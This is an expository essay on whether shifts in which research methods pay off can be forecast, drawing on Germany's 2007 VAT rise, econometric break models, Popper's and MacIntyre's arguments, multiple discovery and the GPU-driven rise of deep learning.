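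German shoppers reacted to the coming tax rise even earlier. D'Acunto, Hoang and Weber (2016), in *The Effect of Unconventional Fiscal Policy on Consumption Expenditure*, used a monthly survey that asked 2,000 German households whether it was a good time to buy durable goods such as furniture and appliances. They compared the answers with those of similar households in France, Sweden and Britain, which had no such tax rise coming. The two groups had behaved alike before the announcement. During 2006 the Germans became more willing to buy, and by November their willingness was 34% higher than the comparison group's.

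The 34% measures survey answers, and actual purchases changed later and by different amounts. The Bundesbank found that willingness to buy began to rise as soon as the tax plans became known at the end of 2005, but spending on durables didn't rise noticeably until the last quarter of 2006. In that quarter, private car registrations were about 25% higher than in the previous one, and sales of furniture, appliances and home improvement materials were up 7%. Households also cut back on other purchases. The bank estimates that, after allowing for early price rises, the effect on total consumer spending in 2006 was close to zero. A forecast of a general spending boom would have been wrong, even though the forecast of a rush to buy cars was right.

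How foreseeable the break was depends on when the forecast was made. In October 2005 forecasters had little basis for predicting it. The Bundesbank notes that politicians had previously either ruled out a tax increase or proposed a smaller one, and D'Acunto and colleagues treat the announcement as unexpected. By December 2005 the planned increase was public, and Germany had raised the tax before, by one percentage point at a time. In May 2006 the Bundesbank discussed possible early purchases in its monthly report, several months before spending on durables rose. This is about as close as either case comes to a break that forecasters foresaw. They had been told the cause and the date, and they had seen people respond to smaller changes of the same kind.

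An announcement can thus bring part of a break forward to the day it is made, and may itself be a surprise. Suppose the chip maker in the laboratory example announces in January that the price of computing will fall by 80% in October. At current staff costs, a result by method B would then cost 30,000 dollars less than one by method A. Rival laboratories that read the announcement may start hiring people who know B that same month. If their competition adds more than 30,000 dollars to the staff cost of a result by B, B will still be more expensive than A in October. A judge that only recalculates costs for the announced date would miss the rise in staff costs, and one that waits until October for the first signs of change would be nine months late.

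### Models that learn from earlier breaks

The German and British cases both relied on something similar having happened before. Several kinds of forecasting model make systematic use of earlier breaks.

Castle and colleagues use a bank as an example of the threshold models mentioned earlier, in which a break begins at a limit. If a bank owns assets worth 100 and owes 95, a fall of 2 in its assets is an ordinary bad month, but a fall of more than 5 makes it bankrupt. The second fall need not be much larger than those the bank has survived. They suggest Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, as a possible example. Such a break can occur without any change outside the usual data, so a forecaster who knows the limit can see the danger growing.

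Many changes are less abrupt than a bankruptcy. A smooth-transition model therefore lets the new relation take over gradually, with a weight of

G = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(s − c)/σ))

Here s is the variable to watch, σ is its standard deviation, c is the value of s at which the transition is half complete, and γ is the steepness. If γ is 3, the new relation has a weight of 5% when s is one standard deviation below c, and 95% when it is one standard deviation above. The weight follows the same S-shape as the learning curve, but it depends on the level of s instead of the number of quarters that have passed.

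In the laboratory, the variable is the price of computing, and the limit is half the old price. A judge that had seen the price cross this limit once or twice could have estimated the limit from results alone, without knowing how each method's costs divide between staff and computing.

In 2011, Castle and colleagues tested a smooth-transition model on artificial series whose average shifted when the previous value passed a limit. The shifts were one, three or five times the standard deviation of the series, and the chance of a shift was 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. For each combination they generated 1,000 series, with either 100 or 1,000 observations to learn from. They counted how often the model's forecasts had a lower mean squared error than forecasts from two simple rules. One rule forecasts that the latest value will repeat. The other, a first-order autoregression, forecasts a partial return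 from the latest value to a fixed average.

When forecasts were made at arbitrary times, the smooth-transition model did best with moderate, fairly frequent shifts, and even then it was only about as good as the two simple rules. It was often worse than they were when the shifts were small, or large but rare. A second test used only histories in which a break came immediately after the forecast was made. Here the model did considerably better than both rules, as long as the shifts were neither very large nor very frequent. Having 1,000 observations reduced the model's difficulties but did not remove them.

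The rare shifts are the most relevant to research. With 100 observations and a 1% chance of a shift at each, a typical history contains one, and nobody can reliably estimate a limit, a steepness and a new average from one example. Castle and colleagues also made the test easier for the model by giving it the correct form, starting the estimation from the true values and discarding histories in which the estimation failed. The second test looked only at moments just before a break, and a real forecaster doesn't know which moments those are. A threshold model sensitive enough to predict breaks can also forecast many that never happen.

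Switching models require fewer assumptions about what causes a break. The forecaster assumes that the world moves between a few states that can't be observed directly, and estimates from past data how likely a move is in each period. If two methods have swapped the lead four times in 40 quarters, the simplest switching model would put the chance of another swap at about 10% a quarter, whatever else was going on.

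A more elaborate version lets the probability of a change depend on something the forecaster can observe. Suppose the price of computing fell sharply before 10 of the 40 quarters, and three of the four changes came in those quarters. The chance of a change is then 30% after a sharp fall and about 3% at other times, which is much more useful than a constant 10%. But if one of those three changes had happened in another quarter, the estimates would be 20% and 7%. With so few events, a forecaster can't tell whether a sign is reliable or only matched the changes by chance. Castle and colleagues report that switching models have not forecast particularly well even in simulations where a switching process generated the data.

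Economists who model banking and currency crises get more examples by combining data from many countries. Someone judging research could likewise learn from breaks in other fields, but only if the same causes have similar effects in each field. The American learning curve illustrates both the attraction and the risk of combining data this way.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, include possible future breaks in the forecast. Their method estimates how long the periods between past breaks lasted and how much conditions differed from one period to the next. It uses these estimates to form a prior for future breaks, meaning a set of probabilities held before new data arrive. The forecast averages over many possible futures, some with new breaks and some without. For interest rates on US Treasury bills, the method gave better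 forecasts than methods that ignore breaks, particularly far into the future.

The advantage at long horizons makes sense. If breaks have come about every ten quarters, the chance of one in the next quarter is roughly 10%, and a forecaster who ignores it will usually be right. The chance of at least one in the next twelve quarters is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. A laboratory about to spend three years building equipment that only method A can use should take that into account, even with no idea of what the break will be. But the prior doesn't show when a break will come or give any reason to favour B over some third method, so it is mainly useful as an argument for keeping options open.

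All these methods need earlier breaks. Castle and colleagues say that a forecaster must have seen at least one past shift to estimate a threshold, and that the response must then stay the same until the next shift. A switching model can't estimate a second state from data that contain no switch. If no breaks have occurred, the prior over future breaks also depends mostly on the forecaster's initial assumptions.

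The laboratory's judge had seen twelve quarters without a break. Even if the true chance of a break had been 22% a quarter, this would have happened about one time in 20. The record was therefore consistent with anything from a break every year or so to no breaks at all. Even from a reliable estimate of that chance, the judge could have learned nothing about cheaper computing.

A forecaster has to work from causes when a break is the first of its kind. The calculation that put the limit at half the old price used the costs of the two methods, so it didn't require an earlier crossing. However, it was possible only because method B already existed and someone had measured its cost.

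## Can a discovery be foreseen without being made?

If nobody had invented method B before the chips arrived, the laboratory's judge would have had to foresee the invention as well as the cheaper computing. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that foreseeing an invention is logically impossible.

### Popper's argument

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that social science can find laws of historical development and use them to predict the next stage of history. He called this belief historicism. His argument, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes from the book's preface, has five steps:

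1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

The first premise is hard to dispute in research, since what a method returns depends on what people know how to do with it. The argument therefore depends on the second premise. If it holds without exceptions, nobody can foresee a shift in returns that comes from a discovery.

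Popper thought the second premise convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this was not a proof. He published a separate proof in 1982, concluding that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The same limit would apply to an AI research judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

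The short version of Popper's argument proves less than it seems to. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that it defines future knowledge as whatever people will know later and don't know now. Nobody has such knowledge today, but a correct forecast of what scientists will come to accept wouldn't count as future knowledge under that definition. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection seems right, though it doesn't affect the 1982 proof. Evidence then has to settle how much new knowledge arrives without warning, and the article expects the amount to be large.

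Popper also allowed more forecasting than his conclusion suggests. He accepted predictions that a development will follow if certain conditions hold, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he considered these typical of natural science. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Popper warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change.

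The laboratory's judge made that mistake by relying on a trend, twelve quarters in which A came out ahead, after the price of computing had changed. It is a conditional prediction that B becomes cheaper than A if that price falls by more than half, and Popper's argument is no reason to distrust it.

### Predicting the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, gave a more concrete version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He argued that nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because predicting it would have meant describing a wheel, and whoever did that would have invented it. MacIntyre calls this kind of invention radical conceptual innovation. According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, it is one of four sources of unpredictability that he finds in human affairs. The other three are that people can't predict some of their own future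 actions, that they try to outguess each other as players do in a game, and that tiny accidents can have large effects. The rivals who bid up the pay of B's specialists after the chip announcement were trying to outguess each other in this way.

MacIntyre argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that the subjects of social science lack the predictability that scientific explanation requires. Taylor agreed with much of this in *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), but traced the unpredictability of many events to how people interpret themselves, which is part of what makes the events what they are. Similarly, if the members of a field change their minds about what the field is for, results that used to count as useful may stop being useful to them, even though nobody has discovered anything.

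In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre accepts that people can plan and predict much of their lives, and considers this essential to a good life. The wheel argument applies only to forecasts that describe the invention. Someone who had never seen a wheel could have noticed that dragging was most of the work of moving stone, and that any way to reduce that work would be valuable.

### Forecasting the payoff but not the discovery

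Someone judging research often doesn't need to describe a discovery in advance. It may be enough to know that a family of methods is about to produce results, or that a constraint is about to ease, as when computing gets cheaper. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to build a set.

In the laboratory, A costs 100,000 dollars a result at the old prices, and B costs 25,000 in staff time and 125,000 in computing. If a discovery cuts B's computing needs to less than 60% of what they are now, B becomes cheaper than A, and the judge can calculate this threshold before anybody has made the discovery. If a series of small improvements has been cutting those needs by 15% a year, and A isn't improving, the judge can also forecast that B will overtake A in a little over three years. The judge can make this forecast without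 knowing what the future improvements will be, but it will be wrong if the trend doesn't continue.

Sometimes people know an idea long before they can use it. Brian Potter, a writer on the history of technology, gives the example of the transistor in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). When Bell Labs went to patent it in 1948, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had already filed a patent for a similar device in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and almost certainly couldn't have with the materials of the time. Someone assessing research in 1930 who had read the patent would have known roughly what to hope for, but a useful forecast would have had to be about materials.

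The reply to Popper and MacIntyre is much weaker when nobody has yet proposed the new direction. A judge that compares methods A and B can't recommend an unknown method C. The language model that Wen, Si and colleagues trained had the same limit, since it chose between ideas that somebody had already written down. A more careful judge could allow some chance that an unlisted method will become the best, but like the prior over future breaks, this is only a reason to keep options open.

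There may also be no problem that anyone recognizes. The person dragging stone knew dragging was hard work, but if a discovery creates a use nobody has wanted before, the judge can't find it by looking for bottlenecks, because nobody is stuck.

### Captain Cook from the shore and from the Moon

Captain Cook's arrival in New Zealand in October 1769 was extrinsically unpredictable for the Maori on the shore, but an observer on the Moon could have foreseen it with a telescope good enough to show both the ship and the coast. Castle and colleagues add that the Maori had no words for many of the things on board, such as cannons. Cook did not know New Zealand's position either, but he was searching for land, so finding some did not wholly surprise him.

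The observer could still have failed. Cloud would have hidden the ship from an optical telescope, though perhaps not from another kind of instrument. Strong winds could have blown the ship off course, or a hidden rock could have wrecked it after the forecast.

During the Cold War, a barrier separated American and Soviet mathematicians. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* retells the story of Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Once contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, Diaconis asked one of them and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Unlike most American mathematicians, someone who had read both literatures in 1980 could have foreseen that this kind of problem would become much easier for Americans when the barrier fell.

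This happens on a smaller scale every year in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and usually submit them in confidence to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. A team may not know that rivals have finished the same protein, even though the archive already holds both submissions.

In each of these cases the forecaster has an advantage because the decisive thing already exists somewhere. The ship was at sea, the Soviet theorems were in print and the protein models were in the archive. This is consistent with Popper's conclusion, which was about what a whole society can know of its own future, because the observer on the Moon belongs to neither society. But much of what looks unforeseeable to one research group depends on work it hasn't seen, and a judge that reads more widely can foresee more of it. The judge loses this advantage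 if nobody anywhere has the missing piece.

### Discoveries made twice

When two people make the same discovery independently, at least its ingredients must have been available to both. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, but both had read the same book on population by Thomas Malthus, as Kevin Kelly points out in his essay *Progression of the Inevitable*.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas collected 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, but they also considered inventions unknowable in advance. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 examples of multiple discovery and observed that people had repeatedly discovered the phenomenon itself since at least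 the early nineteenth century.

Computers can now search for such cases. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2026) describes each paper by two sets of coordinates, which a program learns from chains of citations. The first set places the paper by the work it builds on, and the second by the work that later builds on it. If two papers report the same discovery, later researchers should use them in the same way, so their second sets of coordinates should be close together.

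In an earlier version of the paper, Kim and colleagues applied this method to 332,518 papers from physics journals and found 18,417 pairs from the same year that were closest to each other. They then checked the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations. Of these, 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 cases the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. The other 34 were independent discoveries, so the count of 18,417 pairs probably overstates how often separate teams reach the same result. The method also needs years of later citations, which a forecaster doesn't have.

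The independent cases include some of the most important physics of the last century. In 1964, François Englert and Robert Brout proposed a mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass, and Peter Higgs published the same idea weeks later. An older measure of how far a paper redirects its field puts Higgs's paper in the bottom 0.1%, because Higgs cited Englert and Brout, and the measure lowers a paper's score when later work cites both the paper and its references. A research judge that learned from those scores would have learned to avoid Higgs's idea.

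Lists of famous cases show that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often, as Clancy points out. The estimates vary enormously with the kind of discovery:

| What researchers counted | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Academic research projects, from a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patent applications, from disputes over who invented first | at most about 0.02% |
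| About 190 major inventions, 1800–1970, with several successes or near-successes | 38% |

The last row comes from Potter, who also counted failed attempts and workable descriptions, which raises the share to 55%. Potter suggests that the figure is so much higher because important problems attract more people. Seven men in four countries, unknown to each other, discovered stainless steel when rust was a costly problem for anyone who used steel. New capabilities also attracted more people. Once people began to understand electricity, many thought of using it to send signals, drive machines or make light.

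A discovery that changes which research is productive is important almost by definition, so Potter's figure may be the better guide to such shifts. But some discoveries only turn out to be important later, and fewer people will have been working on those. Potter's list contains both kinds but doesn't separate them.

### Discoveries nobody made

All of these counts leave out the discoveries that people could have made and didn't. Suppose the literature of some decade contains the ingredients of 100 possible discoveries. Researchers make ten of them, including four that more than one team makes independently. A historian who collects simultaneous discoveries will find those four cases, and the ingredients will have been public in every one. But a forecaster who predicted a discovery wherever the ingredients were public would have been right only ten times in 100. Nobody can count the other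 90, because no papers record them.

The low rates for ordinary research suggest that many discoveries are missed. Clancy calculates that if a researcher drops a project that somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes it in the next 20 years. This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but it could rise as researchers learn more about related questions, or fall as the field moves on.

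The First World War provides some indirect evidence. Scientists on each side received the other side's journals more than a year late, and the share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two groups worked on increasingly different subjects each year until the war ended. If discoveries followed automatically from the state of knowledge in 1914, their subjects should have stayed more similar. But the war also gave them different problems to solve and cut off some of the knowledge they had shared, so the divergence doesn't show how many discoveries either side missed despite having the knowledge needed to make them.

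It is also hard to establish that all the ingredients of a discovery were present. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, warns that anyone who claims an invention could have come much earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process, since one minor detail can hold up the invention. The invention also has to be reliable and cheap enough to use. A forecaster has to make the same check without a finished invention to show which details matter.

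Failed attempts are easier to observe than the ingredients of a discovery. Between 1786 and 1831, inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper. Someone who followed them could reasonably have predicted that a machine would one day cut grain, without being able to design it. But a manufacturer who built a reaper factory because of the first few attempts would probably have gone bankrupt long before Cyrus McCormick first ran a reaper in 1831.

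## Did new hardware announce the rise of deep learning?

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Researchers train it on examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between the units until its answers are mostly right. By the 1980s they had an efficient way to do this, called backpropagation. It starts from the errors in the last layer and works backwards to find how each connection should change. Banks used neural networks to read cheques in the mid-1990s, but according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, attempts to use them on larger, more complex images went badly. By 2008 many researchers had moved on to support vector machines, a mathematically elegant method of sorting data into categories. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, became the dominant approach to image recognition within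 a year or two of a contest in 2012.

MacIntyre's argument about the wheel doesn't apply to the rise of deep learning, because the method was already decades old. A forecaster only had to see that it was about to succeed. Much of the change came from hardware, and researchers had been publishing measurements of that hardware since 2004.

### The ImageNet contest

In 2009 a team led by Fei-Fei Li published ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, and in 2010 Li turned part of it into an annual contest. Contestants trained a program on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the program made five guesses about each new photograph. The usual score, top-5 error, is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 winner.

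In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with a neural network now known as AlexNet. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), gives a top-5 error of 15.3% for the winning entry and 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger part of ImageNet. A single network had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

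The result was far outside the recent trend. The best published error on the 2010 contest's photographs had fallen from 28.2% to 25.7% since that contest, and AlexNet cut it to 17.0%. Yet AlexNet's design was much like that of the networks Yann LeCun, a former colleague of Hinton's, had built in the 1990s. It had eight layers, only one more than a LeCun network described in 1998, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 60,000.

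### Signs before October 2012

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are chips that draw the pictures in video games. An ordinary processor works through its instructions largely one after another, while a GPU does the same simple calculation on many pieces of data at once. Oh and Jung (*GPU implementation of neural networks*, 2004) used a GPU to run a neural network about 20 times as fast as before. But the network, which found text in pictures, was small, and they used the GPU only to run it, not to train it.

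A year later, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard came closer to a forecast in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*. They ruled out support vector machines, decision trees and other methods because these need too much access to memory. Neural networks seemed particularly well suited to GPUs. Training ran only 3.3 times as fast at best as on an ordinary processor, but they expected the speedup to grow with each new generation, because GPUs were improving faster than ordinary processors.

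Programmers still had to rewrite every calculation as a series of drawing operations. Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, removed this obstacle with CUDA, a system for programming GPUs in a version of the widely used language C. Nvidia (2006) announced it on 8 November 2006 and promised up to 100 times the speed of traditional approaches. The new cards cost $599 and $449, and the Associated Press's *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) reported that Nvidia was aiming them at hardcore gamers first. Outside gaming, Nvidia (2007) suggested uses in seismic processing, bioscience and financial modelling.

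The evidence became much stronger in 2009, when Raina, Madhavan and Ng found in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that GPUs sped up training more for larger networks. A network with about 0.6 million connections trained 12.9 times as fast on a GPU as on a two-core processor, and one with 45 million trained 72.6 times as fast. For the larger network, a million training examples took 29 minutes instead of almost 35 hours.

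In December of that year, *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reported speed-ups of 95 to 115 times for convolutional networks run on graphics processors. These networks, which include AlexNet, apply the same small filters across a whole picture. Scherer and Behnke wrote that the computing needed had made it impossible to study deep networks of this type on high-resolution images, and that they planned to apply them to natural photographs next. They had correctly identified the hardware, method and task almost three years before the contest.

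In 2009, Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech-recognition network, and the quality of the results surprised him. After presenting them at a conference, he wrote to Nvidia that he had just advised a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy its cards, and asked for a free one, but Nvidia refused.

In March 2010, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues set a record on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, which they described in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They used plain networks and ordinary backpropagation, without the refinements that other researchers had been adding for years. Their best network had 12 million connections and trained for 114.5 hours on a gaming graphics card (GPU). They concluded that hardware progress might matter more than progress in algorithms, and that the approach held great promise for other visual tasks.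 The same group's *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported that groups of such networks beat all previously published methods. Networks trained on GPUs also began to win computer vision contests, as the Google engineer Jeffrey Dean recalls in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022).

GPUs also sped up the training of support vector machines, a use that Steinkraus and colleagues had ruled out. In 2008, Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer used GPUs to train them 9 to 35 times as fast as a standard program did (*Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*).

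| Year | Task on the GPU | Speed-up | Compared with | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Running a small text detector | 20 | Ordinary processor | Oh and Jung |
| 2005 | Training a two-layer network | up to 3.3 | Basic program on an ordinary processor | Steinkraus and colleagues |
| 2008 | Training support vector machines | 9–35 | Standard program | Catanzaro and colleagues |
| 2009 | Training one layer of a deep network without labels | 13–73 | Two cores, optimised program | Raina and colleagues |
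| 2009 | Sparse coding, a rival way to learn without labels | 5–15 | Two cores | Raina and colleagues |
| 2009 | Training a convolutional network | 95–115 | One core | Scherer and Behnke |
| 2010 | Training a plain deep network | 40 | Ordinary processor | Cireşan and colleagues |

The comparisons differ too much to rank the methods precisely.

### Why faster arithmetic favoured neural networks

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The entries in the result don't depend on each other, so hundreds of simple processors on a chip can calculate them at the same time. An ordinary processor calculates them in sequence and spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory.

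AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GPUs, or about 11 days of work for one GPU. An ordinary processor would have needed 550 days if a GPU was 50 times as fast, or three years if it was 100 times as fast. A program that used several cores well would have shortened those times considerably, but the researchers also had to train more than one network. They found, for example, that removing any of the five convolutional layers made the results worse, and each such test takes another training run. A single ordinary processor could not have finished one full run in a year, whereas their two GPUs could do about 66.

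Ordinary progress in computing would have made such networks practical eventually. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro was growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that pace a fiftyfold gain takes six to nine years, so someone who extrapolated from ordinary processors alone would have expected the shift much too late.

Support vector machines also became faster, but they benefited less from the speed. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, the Toronto researchers argue that most vision systems then depended on careful design by people who understood the task, and that such systems improve less with more computing and data than systems that learn everything from examples. They gave this explanation in hindsight, and nobody had measured the difference on large collections of photographs before 2012. By then, however, the researchers' own experiments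 suggested that AlexNet would improve further with faster GPUs and more data.

Hardware wasn't enough. A network with 60 million adjustable numbers can memorise a small collection of pictures and then fail on new ones, and earlier collections held only tens of thousands. In the reprint, the Toronto researchers call the much larger ImageNet collection the essential missing ingredient. They also used a simpler formula for each unit's output, which made a small test network learn six times as fast. To limit memorising, they used dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training. Hinton and colleagues didn't publish dropout until July 2012, so a forecaster in 2010 could have known about the GPUs and the photographs but not this technique.

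The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives larger, and who built the online services that Li's team used to find and label photographs. Karpathy calls AlexNet the "final assembly" and can't think of any single step that would have brought it forward by ten years. On this account, a forecaster who watched only GPUs could have predicted when one part would be ready, but predicting the rest would have required following several unrelated industries.

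### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are the main example. Researchers had convolutional networks by 1982 and were training them with backpropagation by 1989, but the field did not widely accept deep networks as promising until the early 2010s. Hooker blames much of the delay on processors that were bad at multiplying large tables of numbers. Meanwhile, most AI researchers worked on systems of logical rules, which suited the popular programming languages of the time.

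Hooker describes the use of GPUs for neural networks as a fluke that nobody had imagined. That is true of the people who designed the first GPUs. It also seems to be true of CUDA, since Understanding AI reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not specifically thinking about neural networks. But Hooker also cites essays from the early 1980s which argued that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware. This amounts to a conditional prediction of the kind Popper accepted: if such hardware becomes cheap, neural networks will benefit. The essays could not include the reason it became cheap, which was that millions of people wanted better video games. By 2005 graphics cards were in the shops, and Steinkraus and colleagues had already worked out that neural networks suited them, so luck mattered much less from then on.

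### Hardware that failed

Earlier machines had also seemed likely to bring a breakthrough. Thinking Machines, which built a parallel computer called the Connection Machine in 1985, went bankrupt after its initial funding from the US military's research agency ran out. Hooker describes several neural-network chips of the 1990s as promising but short-lived, because each new version cost too much and there was no consumer market to fund it. Steinkraus and colleagues opened their paper by warning that dedicated hardware for machine learning usually "ends up in disaster". One of them had seen or joined several such projects.

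A judge that treated every new parallel machine as a sign of a shift would therefore have raised many false alarms. Steinkraus and colleagues gave a reason to expect more from GPUs. Gamers bought them, so manufacturers kept releasing faster models that still ran the old programs. The argument was good and was published seven years before AlexNet, but the judge could not have tested it on past cases, because no earlier machine for neural networks had been sold to a mass market.

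Dean also misjudged how much hardware was needed. As an undergraduate in 1990, Dean wrote a thesis on training neural networks with many processors, convinced that using 64 processors instead of one would let the networks solve more interesting problems. Dean later estimated that they needed about a million times the computing power of 1990. Dean was right that more computing power would help, but underestimated how much was needed by a factor of more than 15,000. With the right figure, the growth rate quoted by Cireşan and colleagues would have put the break somewhere between 2010 and 2020, a useful forecast in 1990. But nobody could have got that figure without first building the larger networks.

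One expensive project from the GPU years was right to bet on neural networks but ran them on the wrong hardware. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The network learned to pick out faces and cats from unlabelled pictures. According to Hooker, other researchers did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs. A laboratory that took the 2012 result as a reason to buy thousands of ordinary processors would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

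### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics had better reasons than prejudice. GPU speed-ups looked smaller when the comparison was with a well-written program for an ordinary processor. In the tests by Steinkraus and colleagues, an Intel program library more than doubled the training speed without a GPU, so the GPU was only about 1.5 times as fast as the processor using that library. Scherer and Behnke's speed-up of about 100 times was relative to a program that used a single processor core.

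The early victories were also narrow. The MNIST test has 10,000 digits, and Cireşan and colleagues got 35 wrong, compared with 39 for the previous best method. Four fewer errors on an easy task gave little reason to expect a revolution in recognising photographs. More interestingly, a simple old method had caught up with complicated new ones as soon as it had enough computing power, but a reader who looked only at the ranking would have missed that.

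Interest in the hardware was falling. Nvidia's share price dropped 70% by the end of 2008, during the financial crisis, and CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. After two contests with little progress, even Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for the available methods.

Those two contests were weaker evidence than they appeared. AlexNet was the first deep neural network anyone entered, so the earlier results showed only that support vector machines were improving slowly. The judge in the laboratory example would have had the same trouble if nobody had been running method B. One reader of Understanding AI's article defended the sceptics on different grounds, commenting that the parts of AlexNet hadn't worked until somebody combined them.

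Most of the people who acted early already worked on neural networks. Hinton had believed in them since the 1970s, so an outsider could learn little from his enthusiasm in 2009, although his advice to buy GPUs was new and specific. Li, however, was hardly thinking about neural networks when she built ImageNet. Raina and colleagues correctly predicted that much larger networks would become practical, but they expected GPUs to transform learning from unlabelled data first, whereas AlexNet's single networks learned entirely from labelled photographs.

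Others detected the shift soon after the result became public. When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence in October 2012, LeCun stood up and called it a turning point in the history of computer vision. Within months, Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton and the two students.

### How the case meets the six conditions

We can score the case against the six conditions for forecasting a break, first for a forecast made just after CUDA's release and then for one made ten months before the contest.

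| Condition | End of 2006 | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| The break is predictable | Partly: GPUs were improving fast, but ImageNet didn't exist | Mostly: GPUs and ImageNet were both available |
| Relevant information exists | Little: small speed-ups on small networks | Yes: large speed-ups, a digit record and contest wins |
| The forecaster has it | Yes, for readers of a few specialist papers | Yes, but scattered across work on speech, vision and hardware |
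| The model includes it | No | Half: a judge could calculate training time but not accuracy |
| There is a way to choose the model | No | Barely: nobody had compared the rival methods on ImageNet |
| The forecast is accurate enough | No | Enough to justify a trial, but not to predict the date or the margin |

The fourth condition was the main obstacle in 2011. In the laboratory example, the judge could calculate the price of computing at which B would overtake A. A judge in 2011 could calculate that training a network a thousand times the size of LeCun's would take days instead of years, but had no formula for how many photographs the network would recognise. The surest way to find out was to train such a network.

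A careful forecaster at the end of 2011 could have given deep networks a much higher chance of winning at image recognition than most vision researchers did. That would have counted as foreseeing the shift. But nobody had the information needed to be confident that deep networks would win the next contest by more than ten percentage points.

### Chips announced in advance

Chip makers' roadmaps, their published plans for future products, usually give a date and a measure of performance or cost. In November 2009, for example, Nvidia's *2009 Press Releases* (2009) announced a new series of GPUs that would cut the cost of supercomputing by a factor of ten. A laboratory could use that figure in its budget. But the figure applied to supercomputing in general, so it was no reason to expect more from neural networks than from weather models.

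Roadmaps for AI chips are more informative about methods, because the chips' designers now have neural networks in mind. Dean explains that these networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so designers can fit more multiplication circuits on a chip by making each one less precise. According to Hooker, a new generation of chips costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, and a design pays off only if people will use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore build for methods that already have customers.

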